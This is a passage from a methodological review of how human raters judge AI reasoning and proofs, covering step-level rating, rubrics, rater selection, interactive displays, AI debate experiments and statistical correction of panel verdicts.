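To build REVEAL, a data set of answers by three models now long out of date, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) asked raters about single steps of reasoning in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. Raters decided whether each step was relevant, and whether it introduced an outside fact, drew an inference from earlier steps, or did both. Judging facts and judging inferences were separate tasks, which different people could do. Raters who judged inferences assumed that all the outside facts were true, while those who judged facts compared them with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia.

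In one example, a model gives populations of 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, and concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is wrong, but even a rater who knows nothing about either state can see that the conclusion follows from the two figures.

Separate verdicts on evidence and inference show where reasoning fails. In the main part of REVEAL, 77.3% of answers had a step that the evidence did not fully support, while 18.5% had a faulty inference. A single correctness score would have hidden this difference. But an unsupported step can still be true, as were 21 of the 40 that the researchers examined closely.

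Raters still disagreed a good deal about single steps. Five people from a pool of 13 judged each step, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. 18% of answers had at least one step on which no three of the five raters agreed. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that raters who know the subject, such as sports or science, would disagree less.

The study has no comparison with people who judged whole answers, so it can't show how much the smaller questions helped. It does make that comparison for AI judges, though people may gain less or more than they did. On a scale that gives sound and unsound answers equal weight, PaLM 2-L scored 61.9 out of 100 when it judged each answer as a whole and 76.4 when it combined its verdicts on single steps. GPT-3 rose from 35.6 to 71.9.

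A study that asks raters to judge steps must also combine those verdicts into one on the whole argument, which fails if any step is bad. If a rater wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, the rater will reject about 40% of sound ten-step arguments.

Asking about a single step might help raters judge the faulty proof that two odd numbers have an even sum. A rater asked whether "the two numbers are 2k + 1 and 2k + 1" follows from the definition of an odd number may pause over the repeated k. Asking whether those expressions can stand for 3 and 5 would help far more, but only someone who had already found the fault would think to ask that.

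### Clearer rubrics

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric of yes-or-no questions for rating explanations. The rater first checks whether the explanation states a choice and gives a reason, then whether it is grammatical, coherent, concise and so on. An explanation that passes can earn further credit for plausible evidence, and after that for arguing clearly for a point of view.

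The researchers wanted a rubric simple enough for anyone to use, but they tested it with two expert evaluators and GPT-4o. The experts' agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the detailed questions. These figures aren't comparable with kappas, because the researchers devised their own measure of agreement. The figures also don't show how lay raters would do.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric doesn't directly assess the reasoning. The odd-numbers proof would probably pass, because it states a conclusion, gives a reason and offers plausible algebra in good English. The evaluators mostly objected to wordiness in the models' weaker explanations, and wordiness was the quality on which ProofRank's annotators agreed least.

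A good rubric helps raters understand what the researchers are asking. Limiting the choices to yes and no won't make raters any surer if they can't tell whether a step follows.

### Choosing, training and paying raters

Higher pay did not get accurate work from the crowd workers in *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The study paid them more than $30 an hour on average to find errors in step-by-step reasoning, then replaced them with five experts, who needed about two and a half minutes per example. The paper doesn't report how many mistakes the crowd workers made, or whether the instructions were partly to blame. *REVEAL* used three pilot rounds to select and train its raters, but agreement stayed below 0.5.

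*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence on incentives and selection. The researchers recruited 192 people online and asked each of them four questions with two possible answers, covering contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned the model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again.

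Half the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model was especially effective. The bonus made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Everyone received advice, such as asking for specific facts first and testing each answer in a fresh conversation, so the study can't show whether the advice worked.

Participants also took four short tests of reasoning. Accuracy on the main task correlated at 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with skill at syllogisms, and had no detectable link with the other two tests. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy between people. The true link is probably stronger, since four questions are a poor measure of anyone's accuracy. Even so, a researcher who picked raters by a numeracy test should expect a small improvement at best. Testing candidates on sample items from the task itself seems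 more promising, as long as someone independent has established the right answers.

### Interactive displays

A long trace in plain text makes readers search for each number and remember what it stood for. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested three alternatives on school arithmetic. One showed the text a step at a time with coloured highlights. Another turned each step into a line of simple code beside a list of current values. The third drew a graph with a box for each quantity and arrows for the operations between them. All three kept the problem in view and let readers move back and forth through the solution.

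The researchers randomly assigned undergraduates at two American universities to one format each and analysed results from 125 of them. Each student judged ten solutions and had to identify the faulty step in any they called incorrect.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
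| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution incorrect would have scored 90%, more than any group did. Someone who judged at random and called 80% of solutions incorrect would average 74%, almost exactly the score for plain text. Someone who did so 95% of the time would average 86%, almost exactly the score for the graph. The displays might therefore have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Zhou and colleagues defend the imbalance as a way to cover nine kinds of error without tiring people, but it meant that each student saw only one correct solution.

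Students found the faulty step more often with the displays. This is the better evidence that the displays helped, because each solution had four to seven steps and suspicion can't easily explain why students picked the right one. The paper prints the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and response times, which is almost certainly a copying error, but it also reports separate comparisons with plain text for verdicts and faulty steps.

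These students knew all the mathematics they needed, and the displays saved them effort. A graph would help less if the rater didn't know what the arrows meant. Such displays are also harder to use on real output. The researchers marked the wrong step before a language model built the displays, so that the error survived in every version. In an ordinary trace, nobody has marked the error, and a model that redraws the reasoning might correct it unnoticed or introduce another.

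### Opposing arguments

In the exam study, people did somewhat better after reading a case for and a case against each answer. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and also respond to each other, and a person then picks the winner. Researchers hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer, which is right half the time.

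Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates brought no benefit in the first experiments. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) used the same arrangement and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that judges did even better when the debaters were more persuasive.

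Judges in those experiments weren't shown a text they could have understood, whereas a lay rater usually has the whole proof and can't follow it. Experiments without a hidden text are closer to the lay rater's situation, but their results are less consistent.

Recchia and colleagues tried a very short form of debate. Before questioning the model, half of their participants read a model-written argument for each answer. All participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had been right on three of each person's four questions.

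| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Participants, before any help | 55% |
| Participants who only questioned the model | 69% |
| Participants who also read both arguments | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The gap between the two groups could be due to chance, and both would have done better by copying the model's answer every time. Reading both arguments did help on the questions where the model was wrong, which is where a human check matters most. But the people who read both arguments were slightly worse at estimating how likely they were to be right.

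Participants overruled 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers. In 20 of those cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, so participants only had to accept it. In 40 others, they had noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. In a second experiment, participants checked a model's answers by searching the web and became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

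Carro and colleagues tested full debates on 507 people recruited online, none of whom judged more than one. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology. One was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or supported early research into them. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which took three turns each of up to 100 words.

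| Design | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 of 92 people), which is more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.028). But the group began below 50%, so a debate that left everyone guessing at random would also have raised its accuracy, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than random guessing. Final accuracy was 57.6% after debate and 48.8% with the single adviser, but a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if both methods led to equally accurate answers.

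Among the people who read debates before a discussion, 80 of 127 (63.0%) answered correctly, which is firmer evidence that people end up doing better than guessing. After the discussion, which involved two to four people and a neutral coordinator, accuracy was 62.2%. Weighted voting produced the highest accuracy, but the researchers formed those votes from answers they had already collected. The weighting added about four points to the 61.3% accuracy of individual answers from people who had read debates.

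In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates about COVID-19. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. Most people had already heard a good deal about COVID-19, so neither figure is much evidence of how judges would handle an unfamiliar proof.

Debate should help most when one side can point to something the judge can check. A critic of the odd-numbers proof only has to tell the judge to try 3 and 5. Debate would help less with the multiples-of-3 proof that omits a reason, because the judge would need to know how much a proof may leave out.

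### Dividing the work with specialists

Researchers could use lay judges' confidence to decide which answers a specialist should check. After the debates run by Carro and colleagues, the 27.6% of judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. If researchers accepted those judges' answers and sent the rest to a specialist, a quarter of the accepted answers would be wrong.

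In a simpler design, a proof checker or a specialist judges correctness and lay raters judge clarity. The *ProofTeller* study handled correctness by starting from verified proofs. When no formal proof exists, an AI judge can do a first check and specialists can review what it finds.

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this approach on Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proofs of each of the 465 propositions, citing only results available at that point in the book. An AI judge flagged 29 of the 1,395 proofs as wrong, and two mathematically trained authors confirmed 26 of these errors. The judge had faulted the other three proofs, all of propositions about square numbers, for leaving out cubes, which the human proof covers but the propositions don't mention.

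The judge was therefore right about 90% of the errors it reported. This figure does not measure how many errors it missed. The two authors also read 18 of the 371 proofs that took a different route from the human one, and found nothing wrong. If 15% of such proofs were faulty, a random sample of 18 would contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time. They did not review the nearly 1,000 proofs that the judge classified as following the human route. Of these, 64 had passed without further analysis because they cited exactly the same results as the human proof, though a proof can cite the right results and still misapply them.

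To estimate how often a panel approves faulty work, specialists have to check random samples of both the work it approved and the work it rejected. For example, if a lay panel judges 1,000 proofs, specialists might check 100 of those it approved and 100 of those it rejected.

| Panel's verdict | Proofs | Sound, in the specialists' sample | Estimated sound | Estimated unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
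| Approved | 700 | 80 of 100 | 560 | 140 |
| Rejected | 300 | 20 of 100 | 60 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 620 | 380 |

The estimated share of sound proofs drops from the panel's 70% to 62%. The panel misjudged roughly 200 proofs, including 140 of the 380 unsound ones (37%), which it approved. If specialists had checked only the rejected proofs, as Li and colleagues mostly did with their AI judge, they would have found some that deserved approval but missed the 140 unsound proofs the panel had approved.

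In general, let a be the share of proofs that the panel approves. Let s be the share of sound proofs in the approved sample and r the share in the rejected sample, with m and n proofs in the two samples. The corrected estimate is

a·s + (1 − a)·r

and its variance is

a²·s(1 − s)/m + (1 − a)²·r(1 − r)/n

The standard error is 3.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 68%. This interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the specialists.

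The lay panel contributed little to this estimate. If specialists had checked 200 proofs at random, without a panel, the interval would have been about 55% to 69%. A more accurate panel would have helped more. If 95 of the 100 proofs it approved and 5 of the 100 it rejected had been sound, its verdicts would have roughly halved the margin of error.

Each AI system needs its own samples. Suppose the panel also approves 70% of a second system's proofs, but only 60 of the 100 in the approved sample are sound, while the rejected sample again has 20 sound proofs out of 100. The corrected figure for that system is 48%. Researchers who reused the first system's correction would report 62% for both and miss a difference of 14 points. Such a difference could easily arise if the second system wrote more persuasively.

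The correction works for averages, but it can't identify which of the 700 approved proofs are unsound, so it doesn't help someone who needs to rely on one of them.

### What to report about a panel

Readers need to know what the raters had studied, whether they could read the notation, how the researchers found them, and whether they had links to the authors. A paper can disclose such links in one sentence. Li and colleagues, for example, state that their two experts were the paper's second and third authors. Readers can then consider whether the two experts wanted the AI judge to look reliable, and whether seeing its written analysis of each error made them more likely to agree with it.

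A report should also give the number of items each person rated. REVEAL includes all five labels for each judgement with anonymous rater codes, so anyone can calculate how much the results depend on one or two people. Its authors disclose that they provided about 5% of the labels.

Rules for excluding people can change a result, particularly if researchers choose the rules after seeing the data. Recchia and colleagues registered their rule in advance and replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. Zhou and colleagues looked at response times after the experiment and removed the four students, out of 129, whose averages were below 20 seconds or above 400. Removing so few probably made little difference, but reporting the results with and without them would have shown whether it did.

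Planted errors, like those in the study of six reasoning formats, show what a panel can detect. A report should give the share of each kind of error that raters caught, along with false alarms on sound items. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because raters who catch every wrong sum may still overlook a missing step. In the study by Golovneva and colleagues, experts examined 965 pieces of machine reasoning and found a missing step in 396 but an arithmetic error in only ten. Those pieces came from an old model, and the mix of errors will differ for current models.

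Finally, raters may ask a chatbot for the answer. Their scores then measure the chatbot's judgement, and several raters who consult the same one will share its mistakes and agree closely. Planted errors are poor protection, since a good model will find many of them and the panel will look unusually careful. Recchia and colleagues reviewed the 72 cases in which people had overruled a wrong answer and found one participant who had broken the rules by consulting an outside source. The true number could be higher, because they had only the chat logs and participants' own notes to check.

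Zhou and colleagues had their students work in a classroom, where supervision makes secret use of AI harder. A report on an online study should state whether the rules banned AI tools, whether the software blocked copying or recorded when people left the page, and how many raters admitted using AI when asked afterwards, with no loss of pay for admitting it. Written justifications, which REVEAL's raters had to provide, are weaker evidence of human work now than in 2024, since a rater can now have a chatbot write them too.
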